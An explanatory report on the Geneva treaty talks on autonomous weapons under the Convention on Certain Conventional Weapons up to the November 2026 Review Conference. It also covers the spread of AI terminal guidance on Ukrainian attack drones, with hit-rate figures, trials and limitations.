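# Treaty talks on autonomous weapons and the spread of AI-guided weapons in Ukraine and Gaza

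## What is an autonomous weapon, and how does the Geneva convention make rules?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human action. These weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots", include gun mounts on warships and small exploding aircraft, and they do not have to use artificial intelligence. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the Convention), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to work for two more years on an instrument that may or may not be legally binding. During the talks, the armies fighting in Ukraine and Gaza began using AI in several ways to help choose and hit targets. News reports tend not to distinguish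 between these uses, only some of which involve autonomous weapons.

### Who picks the target

The simplest way to tell the forms apart is to ask who decides to hit this particular truck, radar or house.

The pilot of an ordinary first-person-view drone, a small quadcopter carrying an explosive charge, makes all the decisions. The pilot watches the camera feed through goggles, finds a target such as a truck, judges that it belongs to the enemy and steers the drone into it, while software only keeps the aircraft steady. The pilot can break off the attack until the last second, as long as the radio link holds. The drone's main weakness is its vulnerability to jamming, which is radio interference that cuts its link to the operator or its satellite navigation.

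One remedy is terminal, or "last-mile", guidance, which is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target the operator has already picked. The pilot flies the same quadcopter to the area and marks the truck on the screen. The software then follows the truck's image and closes in, even if jamming cuts the link. The human has still chosen the target and ordered the attack, but can't correct a mistake once the link is lost. Some older weapons work in a similar way. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) gives the example of the HARM, an American missile that homes in on the emissions of a radar its crew identified beforehand. He argues that such a weapon improves its own aim but does not select a target. Whether a weapon selects targets depends on its settings as well as its hardware, though. A homing weapon begins to select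 targets if the crew widens its release parameters so that it may lock on to any member of a class inside a search area.

The Israeli-made Harpy does this by design. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and destroys itself in the attack. Before launch, people choose the type of target (enemy radars), load a library of known hostile radar signatures and set the area. After launch, the Harpy searches for emissions, compares each one with the library and attacks a match without anyone confirming the choice. The weapon therefore selects which radar it strikes and when. The Turkish news outlet Anews wrote in an explainer after the November 2026 conference that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will hit, or where, or when.

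American warships have carried one such weapon, the radar-guided Phalanx gun, since 1980. It searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires without operator input during the engagement. According to Sari, such systems have remained fairly uncontroversial because navies and armies have used them mostly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. He expects better sensors and machine learning to widen the range of targets and settings. He does not think a deployed weapon can realistically run the whole targeting process alone at present, from finding possible targets to checking whether the intelligence is sound. Even headquarters, which have far more computing power and data, have not automated the whole process.

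A target-recommendation system falls outside this scale because it is software that proposes people or places to attack, not a weapon, and it leaves the approval and the strike to humans. The United States military's Project Maven runs computer vision over drone video and satellite images to detect and classify objects, then passes its annotations to human analysts. Israel's Habsora goes further and generates suggested targets. Sari observes that some systems inform a decision that remains open, while others may reduce the operator's role to confirmation. A person can therefore approve every strike and still have less say in choosing the target than the crew that programmed a Harpy.

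### Why states have no agreed legal definition

There is little dispute about the core idea. The United States Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the laws of war, uses nearly the same words. But Sari points out that "select" has no authoritative meaning. If a crew tells a weapon to look for a certain type of armoured vehicle and the weapon finds one, the machine may have selected the target alone, or the crew and the machine may have selected it together. The interpretation affects which weapons a rule would cover.

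Military practice does not settle what counts as selecting a target, because armed forces do it in many steps. In NATO's process for planned attacks, staff locate and describe a candidate, check the intelligence, ask whether the candidate is a lawful target, rank it against others, and confirm its identity again before anyone fires. A machine could take over any one of these steps. Diplomats in Geneva have tried to address this by adding a third verb, "identify", but have found it no clearer. Sari counts at least five senses of it in their debates, from a sensor detecting an object to a legal finding that the object is a military target. Fewer weapons count as autonomous if a weapon must identify, select *and* engage by itself than if one of the first two functions is enough. Many governments have an interest in the outcome because they own weapons near the boundary. Britain suggested in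 2018 that the Phalanx detects targets according to its controller's parameters but does not select them by its own reasoning, and at the March 2026 session some delegations worried that the draft wording would cover ordinary homing missiles.

The text that the Geneva experts adopted in September 2026 contains what their chair called a "working characterization" of autonomous weapons. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he explained shortly before its adoption that it applies based on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It covers a system if the personnel behind an attack have named only a class of targets and the system determines which members to attack. It does not cover a system if they have chosen a specific target or group of targets, such as one particular formation. On that reading, it covers a Harpy but not a drone with terminal guidance.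 The characterization is a description for the purposes of the talks, and states took on no duty by accepting it. At the same session, Türkiye put on record that it regarded the characterization as descriptive and open to later revision.

### The law that already applies

No special treaty on autonomous weapons exists, but international humanitarian law, the body of rules on how to fight, covers every weapon, old or new. Three of its duties come up constantly:

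- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the former.
- **Proportionality.** They may not launch an attack if they expect it to harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions.** They must take feasible steps to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one.

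These duties fall on people, and a commander who uses a target-recommendation system has the same duties as one who works from paper maps. Autonomous weapons create a timing problem because the actual target is chosen after the decision to launch. According to Sari, the ICRC's position is that the operator must finish verifying the target before activating the weapon. Sari argues that this is not fully possible, because the duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, which nobody yet knows at launch. The proportionality judgement has the same problem, since it has to follow verification.

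The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows how the gap could kill people. If an army uses a civilian bus to move troops, the bus is a lawful target only while that use lasts. A weapon sent to hit such buses might arrive after they have gone back to carrying civilian passengers. A tank does not become a civilian object in this way, so the ICRC wants states to confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. It also wants states to forbid their use against people. Neither limit is part of existing law. The argument in Geneva is over whether to add such rules or rely on the existing duties, which all sides accept.

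### How the Convention makes rules

The Convention is separate from the better-known Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians. It came into force on 2 December 1983 and has 128 states parties, according to the United Nations' record of the treaty, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*. Robert in den Bosch, chair of the Geneva experts, stressed in a 2025 briefing to UN delegates (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*) that the parties include all the major military powers, which is not true of some other weapons treaties.

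The treaty's main text contains general provisions, and the restrictions are in separate protocols, each a binding set of rules on one class of weapon or its effects. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, lasers designed to blind, and the clearing of unexploded munitions after a war. The parties added the fourth in 1995 and the fifth in 2003. A government that joins the Convention must accept at least two protocols and may decline the rest, so a new protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that accepted it. The Convention also does not provide inspectors or penalties.

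A new protocol usually takes shape through three bodies. The parties meet every year to set the work programme and the budget. They can assign a subject to a group of governmental experts (GGE), and in 2016 they created one for autonomous weapons, which began work in 2017. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations. Any party may take part, and other states, the ICRC, academics and campaign groups may attend as observers. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists only ten meeting days for 2026, five in March and five in late August and early September. Between sessions the chair revises a draft, called the "rolling text", which the delegations then debate again.

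The third body is the Review Conference, the Convention's main decision-making meeting, which the parties hold about every five years. According to a United Nations document prepared for the 2001 conference, Article 8 of the treaty allows the Review Conference to consider amendments, as well as proposals on kinds of weapon that no existing protocol covers. The seventh Review Conference took place on 16–20 November 2026 and ran over into the early hours of the 21st.

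The expert group works under a mandate, an agreed instruction that sets its subject, its deadline and what it must deliver. The 2023 mandate told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the phrase "without prejudging its nature" mainly left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Delegates could therefore draft and redraft rules for three years without starting to negotiate a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, asked the November conference for a negotiating mandate that would give states a year to negotiate a new protocol. The conference instead told the experts to continue developing an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and, according to Anews, to recommend its legal form at the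 end.

All these bodies decide by consensus, which means a decision passes only if no state party objects. A delegation can let a decision through by staying silent, but a single objection blocks it, however many states support it. This applies to mandates as well as to the final text of a protocol. Anews reports that in October 2026, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The committee decides by majority, but its vote did not bind the talks in Geneva a month later.

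Giving every state a veto also affects which texts pass, because all 128 states can agree more easily on a text that requires no concessions from those opposed to new law. In September, Türkiye said it was ready to join the consensus on the experts' report, on the understanding that the elements created no new obligations. It also repeated that it did not want the group's work to become the basis of a binding treaty.

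Human Rights Watch accuses some governments of "weaponizing" the rule to prevent progress. In den Bosch defended the slower approach in his briefing, arguing that a quick agreement with little support among the militarily important states would be worth less than a later one that everyone supports. His argument has some merit, since a ban does not directly restrain a weapon's main makers if they stay out of it, but it depends on a later agreement actually being reached.

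### Two ideas about timing

The pacing problem is the claim that law develops more slowly than the technology it is meant to govern. In den Bosch gave a version of it when he recalled that his group had begun with "a concern of the future" and now faced "a topic of today". Slow lawmaking is different from plain refusal, since a government can stop a rule by objecting at a Review Conference even if the weapon has not changed in decades.

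David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the Collingridge dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they cannot foresee its harms well enough to know what to change or to justify the effort. By the time the harms are clear, the economy and people's habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Faster lawmaking would solve the pacing problem but not this dilemma, because lawmakers who act early may write the wrong rule. An army would reach the late stage when its factories, training and battle plans all depended on the weapon. In the joint statement that Human Rights Watch published before the November conference, Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International urged states to open negotiations before autonomous weapons "become entrenched in military practice".

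## What did the Geneva talks agree between 2013 and September 2026?

The parties to the Convention put autonomous weapons on their agenda in 2013 and agreed on a non-binding outline of possible rules on 4 September 2026. Most of their decisions in between concerned procedure, such as how long to meet and what the meetings could produce.

### From informal meetings to a draft

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running account of the talks, the 2013 annual meeting told its chair to bring experts together only to discuss, informally, the questions these weapons raised. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the Fifth Review Conference set up the formal expert group in 2016. In 2019 the group agreed on guiding principles, which are not legally binding.

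The Sixth Review Conference, on 13–17 December 2021, agreed only that the experts should continue their talks, though it could have opened negotiations on a protocol. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) records that they met twice that year, for a week each time.

The experts' report of May 2023 had more substance. Its central legal point, according to the Robotic Warfare Blog (2023), was that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that armies must not use a system if they cannot do so within that law. This adds nothing to existing duties. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the report also advised states to limit the types of target a weapon can engage, and how long and over how wide an area it can operate. A weapon that searches a military airfield for ten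 minutes has fewer chances to hit a civilian than one that searches a province for a day.

In November 2023 the parties gave the group its mandate to formulate the elements of an instrument. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) of a later annual meeting reproduces the mandate in full. The group was to meet for ten days every year, consider the Convention's existing protocols as an example, and finish "preferably before the end of 2025". The final deadline was the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, and the group used nearly all of that time.

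The group's Dutch chair, In den Bosch, compiled the first rolling text from governments' proposals and put it forward at the second session of 2024. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (2025) by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), opens with the proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This allowed delegations to accept a paragraph provisionally and move on, but it also left every paragraph open to objections until the final evening.

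In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu (2025) judged in October 2025 that delegations were still divided over how to define the weapons and how to ensure human control, and that the group might fail to agree. The group reached agreement in September 2026. Liu also forecast that negotiations on a binding treaty might not begin until after 2026, which has so far proved more accurate.

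The annual meeting of November 2025 shows how weak the Convention's process had become. The parties had planned three days, but in September the coordinators of three of the Convention's groups of states reported that they could not find anyone to chair it. The Non-Aligned Movement eventually nominated a Ugandan diplomat, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero, on the understanding that the meeting would last one day and skip the general debate. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Varella (2025) in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*. Varella, who follows the talks for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, was not surprised that few people wanted such posts, since some states had tied up earlier meetings by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure or by blocking observers. The meeting was still necessary, because delegates used it to approve the dates and budget for the experts'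 last two sessions.

In den Bosch kept revising the draft through 2026. UNODA lists versions from June, July and 3 September, along with a separate set of suggestions on how to characterise the weapons. On 3 September he told delegates that they had a day and a half left, according to an automatic transcript of the session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). He moved the paragraphs on the human role to an informal meeting that evening because many delegations regarded them as a single package.

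On Friday 4 September he proposed to "stop the clock", which in diplomacy means keeping the official date unchanged while talks continue, and called the delegations back for 7:30 pm. They reached consensus overnight, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Press reports therefore date the agreement to 5 September, while the official record dates it to 4 September.

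### How many days did the experts meet?

In den Bosch gave figures for the group's formal sessions during his three years as chair when he presented the report to the diplomats preparing the Seventh Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the meeting.

| Year | Sessions | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7–11 March, 25–29 July | 10 |
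| 2023 | 6–10 March, 15–19 May | 10 |
| 2024 | two sessions | 10 |
| 2025 | two sessions, the second on 1–5 September | 10 |
| 2026 | 2–6 March, 31 August–4 September | 10 |
| **Total** | | **50** |

These meeting days were spread over four and a half years (1,643 days), so the experts met formally on about one day in 33. This count excludes the annual meetings, the Review Conferences and the chair's informal consultations, which he described as numerous.

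The count of 50 days excludes the informal meetings of 2014–2016 and the group's sessions of 2017–2021. If those years also averaged ten days each, the estimated total for the thirteen calendar years from 2014 to 2026 would be 130 days, or 26 working weeks. The parties chose this pace themselves when they wrote ten days a year into the mandate. Money was also short. The parties scheduled the 2026 meetings "subject to available resources" and urged one another to pay what they owed.

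### What does the elements text contain?

The agreed elements cover how to characterise the weapons, how humanitarian law and its related prohibitions apply, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and accountability. Switzerland called the underlying design a "two-tier approach", in which states prohibit certain systems and regulate the others.

The group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, as France reminded delegations on 3 September, so they argued over single verbs. Some would not accept "shall" because treaties use it. In den Bosch thought that "should" might weaken existing duties. Several paragraphs ended up with "must", and Türkiye stated on the last day that it read the word as referring only to obligations each state already has.

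**Which weapons the text covers.** The characterisation is based on what a system can do. The United Nations transcript of the final day shows that the group had declined proposals to base it on a system's design purpose or primary function. Under a purpose test, a manufacturer could market a drone as one for human pilots, and an army could then switch on its autonomous attack mode and argue that the rules did not apply. The capability test makes the category very wide. On the chair's reading, it includes a ship's gun with an automatic mode even if the crew normally fires it by hand, though inclusion does not by itself make a weapon forbidden.

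The verb "identify", which Sari finds has several meanings, was removed from the draft and later restored. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair put it back beside "select and engage" in the version he presented that January. He also added a subparagraph to reassure those who feared the verb would narrow the category, but some observers thought this was inadequate. In den Bosch still used all three verbs when he explained the characterisation on the last day.

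The ICRC counted four paragraphs of prohibitions in the July 2026 draft and gave particular weight to the one against using an autonomous weapon if the attacker cannot anticipate its effects and limit them as humanitarian law requires. For example, if an army wanted to release a weapon that looks for engine heat above a road that refugees also use, and its staff could not tell what the weapon was likely to hit, the paragraph would forbid the launch. Existing law would forbid it too, because it already bans indiscriminate attacks. The paragraph would mainly help by tying that ban to unpredictable behaviour, a specific defect that engineers can test for. It was not among the main changes that In den Bosch listed in September.

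**Human judgement and control.** The July draft required human judgement and control over autonomous weapons and set out four measures to implement this. The ICRC wanted to keep that level of detail. The January version had used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which allows looser supervision of a defensive gun on the open sea than of a weapon over a town. The chair had also moved the concept from the part on existing humanitarian law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons.

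The move left open whether human control is a new duty or only a way of carrying out existing ones. In den Bosch described the final requirement as control and human judgement *to ensure compliance* with the international law of armed conflict. Türkiye insisted that the words set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Reuters reported that Washington wanted flexibility in the passages on human judgement. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) had warned in August that, with the talks focused on legal compliance, delegates might play down the broader importance of human control over force. If control matters only as a means to lawful attacks, an army that believes its software complies with the law better than its soldiers do has an argument for removing the soldiers. Someone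 who thinks a person should always answer for a decision to kill would reject that argument even if the software did comply better.

Another contested passage covered how a weapon may change its own mission. In January the draft would have had states ensure that a system could not "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, wording that made some observers uneasy. In September the chair adopted "material" throughout, because he found words such as "substantially" too vague. Türkiye then recorded its understanding that a weapon may still act autonomously within parameters a person has approved, including for navigation and self-protection. Autonomous navigation is fairly harmless, but self-protection could become a large exception, since a machine that fires on whatever threatens it is selecting a target.

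**Testing, review and accountability.** The remaining measures apply from design to use. The July draft would have had states test the weapons in realistic and varied conditions and ensure that their functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets were adequately predictable and reliable. It would also have required traceability (investigators can reconstruct what the system did) and explainability (people can find out why). Some delegations objected that concepts in this passage were not agreed terms of humanitarian law. In den Bosch kept it because many others valued it highly, and added clarifications of what the terms meant in this context.

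He made a small change there that softens the duty. He said it is difficult to ensure that people actually understand a system, so the revised wording would ensure that they *can* understand it. A commander who never read the manual might satisfy the new wording if the manual explained the system well enough.

Other wording became firmer over the year. In January, some observers complained that the text only recommended legal reviews, which check whether a new weapon is lawful, and that it left out previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. That language was back by July. On the last day, Türkiye listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those that used "must", although the chair had by then adjusted several passages to allow for differences in national obligations.

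### What did earlier drafts lose?

The clearest loss was a provision to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It was in the rolling texts of May and December 2025 but was gone by July 2026, before the final session. Without it, an army could direct such a weapon at objects that are military only because of their present use, such as a civilian bus carrying troops. The ICRC asked the group to restore the restriction.

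It also proposed a new prohibition on autonomous weapons that the presence or approach of a person triggers, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC gave three reasons:

- It finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which such a weapon would not put civilians, the wounded and surrendering soldiers at serious risk.
- Police and security forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law permits force only as a last resort.
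- Armed groups and criminals could acquire or modify them.

Neither proposal was among the main changes in den Bosch announced on 3 September.

In den Bosch, the chair, announced the deletion of paragraph 34 of the July draft, one of the four paragraphs of prohibitions. Austria and Brazil regretted its removal, and Austria said it had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. In den Bosch explained that the paragraph had gone through many versions and that neither "shall" nor "should" would work in it, and suggested that future negotiators might return to the matter. The production of forbidden weapons had also caused difficulty in January, when the draft had an exception for developing and acquiring them for training and for work on countermeasures. The chair said he had taken this exception from the treaty on cluster munitions, and critics replied that he had left out that treaty's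 reporting duties. Armenia said the September revision also lacked any provision on the transfer of autonomous weapons to other countries and the risk of their diversion.

Most of the governments that spoke on 3 September were willing to accept the revised draft. South Korea was ready to accept it unchanged, though it would have preferred some points to be handled differently, and Canada said the text had found its "landing zone". Switzerland and Austria called it a minimum, and the Swiss delegate warned that further cuts would endanger the whole package.

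More changes followed anyway. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a strict treaty, told Reuters that states had "substantially diluted" three years of work in the last hours, and The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that she accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. Austria, which had joined the consensus, made much the same complaint the following week. It said that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, but it still considered the remaining elements a solid basis for negotiations. In den Bosch called the agreement a "monumental result" because all delegations had accepted the substance by consensus.

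The experts recommended that the Review Conference consider and endorse the elements, and that it decide by consensus how the group's work would continue. Neither recommendation called for treaty negotiations.

### How much support was there for a treaty, and by when?

On 5 September 2025, Brazil read out a statement, separate from the consensus text, for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. When its sponsors submitted it as a working paper to the annual meeting in November, the number of states had grown to 44. They included France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan, but not the United States, Russia, China, India or Israel. Britain did not sign either, which Article 36 criticised in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

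In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the text, 66 of them parties to the Convention. It also counted 130 countries in favour of some kind of binding instrument. The larger figure includes governments that supported a treaty in principle but had not endorsed this draft or a start date, so it is a poor guide to how many would have begun work in November.

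Under Article 8 of the Convention, as Stop Killer Robots describes it, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN must convene a conference to negotiate it if a majority of the 128 parties (at least 65) agree. The 66 states that had declared themselves ready to use the draft as a starting point would have been just enough if they had all agreed to a conference. However, some might not have, because voting for a conference that major military powers oppose is a bigger commitment than approving a draft as a starting point.

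Votes in the UN General Assembly are another measure of support. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on a draft resolution before the full Assembly votes in plenary. The two counts can differ because some delegations are absent or change their position, so a committee count from one year should not be compared with a plenary count from another.

The UN General Assembly plenary adopted resolution 79/62 in 2024, and the briefing that in den Bosch gave to UN delegates the following year was part of the consultations held under it. In 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/57, which called on the Convention's parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The October 2026 draft called for the negotiations themselves. Anews reported 163 votes for the draft, but these were cast in the First Committee and do not show how the plenary would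 vote.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for a binding treaty, but by that summer the target had slipped. On 25 August he and the president of the ICRC jointly urged states to decide at the November conference to start negotiating one, and the ICRC proposed holding the negotiations in 2027. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference agreed to more talks without committing to a binding result.

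## How did AI guidance spread on drones in Ukraine?

Terminal guidance software spread in Ukraine because jamming kept cutting pilots off from their drones just before impact. In August 2024 the government announced its first purchase of small attack drones with this software, according to Forbes Ukraine's *Україна проводить тендер на закупівлю 10 000 дронів із донаведенням*. In September 2026 the defence ministry claimed that the number of hits with AI guidance had grown tenfold since January. It did not publish the number, and the better-known figures for Ukrainian drones cover every type, including those a person steers all the way to the target.

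### Why pilots lose the link near the target

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, gave the fullest account of radio jamming in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out radio signals within about 200–300 metres. Larger, generator-powered jammers disrupt signals over much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of the country's Unmanned Systems Forces.

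Even without jamming, hills and buildings can block the signal as a drone descends towards its target. The picture also reaches the pilot two to three seconds late, according to CSIS. A truck driving at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so a pilot who steers at the truck on the screen is aiming behind it.

### How the software finishes the attack

VGI-9 is one of the most widely used guidance systems in Ukraine, according to manufacturers who spoke to CSIS. An attack with it has five steps:

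1. The pilot enters a PIN code before the mission to activate the targeting function. Russian troops who capture the drone can't use that function without the code.
2. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area by hand, watching the camera feed and a reading of how badly interference is affecting the signal.
3. If the drone meets jamming on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds its height, speed and direction until it has passed through.
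4. The pilot finds a target, confirms it visually and locks the system on to it, ideally from outside the range of any jammer beside it.
5. The software flies the drone into the target. The pilot can still make small corrections if the link survives, for example to aim at thinner armour.

The equipment for the last two steps is a camera and a small computer board that fit where the drone's front camera normally sits. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated its version to CSIS. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the truck on the screen. One algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame, while another controls the motors, turning the drone left if the truck drifts to the left of the picture. A neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline because its apparent size and shape change as the drone approaches. The drone needs no radio signal for this because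 the camera and computer are on board.

The software usually flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. The pilot needs to lock on before a jammer cuts the link to the drone. If a vehicle's jammer reaches 300 metres, locking on from 500 metres leaves 200 metres to spare, or ten seconds at 20 metres a second. But if the pilot can't make out the vehicle until the drone is 250 metres away, the jammer may cut the link first.

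Many guidance modules include automatic target recognition, software that picks out possible targets in the drone's video. Developers have extended its range from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions, according to CSIS. One kit, ZIR, recognises tanks, artillery and infantry, as well as civilian cars and minivans. If a pilot confirms the target, the software only makes the pilot's choice easier. A drone that attacks without that confirmation selects its own target. Experts say Ukraine's Hornet can do this, according to *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026).

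### Where the guidance fails

Terminal guidance is not very precise. Operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone will probably hit a tank but not necessarily its weakest point, so it may disable the tank without destroying it.

Moving targets are harder to hit. If the drone and vehicle approach each other head-on, the drone has little time to correct its course, and if the vehicle crosses the drone's path, the drone has to keep realigning. The maker of VGI-9 claims that its system can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h, and the maker of ZIR claims up to 64 km/h.

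Both armies also set up inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, and they hide real equipment under nets and foliage. Developers have to retrain their recognition models on new footage as the disguises change. Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade the camera image, and dense towns confuse both software and experienced pilots. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then veered away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

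Rob Lee, an American analyst of the Russian military, judged in December 2026 that automatic target recognition still made a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian analyst Oleksii Hetman explained that the computer compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the flight to match, but does not understand the situation as an operator does. If a drone had locked on to a truck and then lost its link to the operator, it would keep going even if the crew raised a white flag.

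### The cable that does the same job without AI

Fibre-optic control is an alternative to AI guidance for drones that face jamming. The drone unrolls a thin glass cable behind it that carries the pilot's commands and the camera picture, so there is no radio signal to jam. The pilot sees the target until impact and can call off the attack at any point. But the drone can't fly further than its cable reaches, and it still needs a skilled pilot.

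Both armies struggled to make machine-learning drones work at the front in 2024 and early 2025, and turned to producing more fibre-optic drones, according to the Institute for the Study of War. By September 2026, fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, so the figure may not be typical. But it shows that a large force can rely mainly on fibre-optic drones, which resist jamming and leave a person in control until they hit.

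### How much does guidance improve the hit rate?

Terminal guidance raises the share of attacks that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to CSIS. Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, based these figures on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She did not count strikes herself, but writes that several interviewees from different units and companies agreed on the figures. Many of the interviewees had reason to be optimistic, since the companies sell the modules and the officials want money to buy them. Bondar used to advise the Ukrainian government, according to GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. CSIS says no sponsor paid directly for the study.

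DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports a similar result from one brigade, whose hit rate rose from 20% to 80% with modules from The Fourth Law. The data were preliminary, and a brigade that adopts a new system early may have better pilots than most.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline hit rate. CSIS summarises it as three to four times, which fits a rise from 20% to 70–80%. From 10%, the improvement would be seven or eight times. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30–50% of the time without the software, so reaching 70–80% with it would be an improvement of only 1.4 to 2.7 times, which means the software helps weaker pilots most. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, which matters to an army short of people.

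The saving in drones follows from simple arithmetic. If each drone has the same chance *p* of hitting, an army needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average:

- At 10%, it needs 10 drones.
- At 20%, it needs 5.
- At 70%, it needs about 1.4.
- At 80%, it needs 1.25.

The average number of drones needed per hit therefore falls from 5–10 to about 1.3. CSIS reports that hitting a target now often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Eight or nine drones per hit corresponds to a hit rate of 11–13%, so the two sets of figures are consistent. But both come from the same interviews, so one does not confirm the other.

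Averages understate the benefit of guidance to a commander who needs to be fairly sure of a hit. For at least a 90% chance of one hit, a commander needs 15 drones at a hit rate of 15%, but only two at 75%. These figures assume that each attempt is independent, which isn't true under jamming. A jammer that stops the first drone will probably stop the next one too, so some targets use up far more unguided drones than the average suggests.

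The modules are cheap. CSIS puts the price of The Fourth Law's module at $50–100, and DroneXL puts it at about $70. The average cost of a hit is the price of a drone, including any module, divided by its hit rate. If a $100 module raises the hit rate from 15% to 75%, it lowers the cost per hit for any drone that costs more than $25 without the module. For an expert pilot whose hit rate rises only from 50% to 70%, the module lowers the cost per hit only if the drone costs more than $250. Some drones also need their analogue camera replaced with a digital one, which raises the cost.

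### The September 2026 trial

In the best public test so far, held in 2026, the defence ministry and Brave1, the state programme that supports Ukrainian defence companies, gave guidance modules from seven manufacturers the same task. According to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving target more than 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A manufacturer passed if its drone hit at least twice in three attempts. Six of the seven passed, and the organisers recommended their products for purchase.

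This result fits the CSIS figures fairly well. A system that hits 75% of the time would pass such a test 84% of the time, so about six of the seven should pass. If all seven systems hit only half the time, six or more would pass in only one trial out of 16. But the sample is tiny, and the published conditions included neither jamming nor decoys. The organisers also had an interest in good results because they want the army to use the technology as widely as possible.

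The ministry's description of the task leaves some doubt about whether the pilot or the software picked the target. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* translates the ministry as saying that the drone had to "detect and acquire" the vehicle. РБК-Україна's headline, *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль* (2026), means "the drone finds and destroys the target by itself". The ministry maintains that a person decides on every use. If the pilot had already identified the vehicle, this was terminal guidance, but if the pilot only sent the drone towards an area and the software found a vehicle there, it was closer to an autonomous weapon as the Geneva experts characterise one. The same module could work either way, depending on how a unit uses it.

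### How many drones have AI guidance?

Ukrainian officials publish many figures on production and strikes but few on guidance.

| Year | Drones made in Ukraine | Drones' share of strikes | Drones with AI guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 2 million | – | 10,000 on order, or 0.5% |
| 2025 | about 4.5 million (estimate) | 60% in November; at least 80% by the president's count | an estimated aim of half of purchases |
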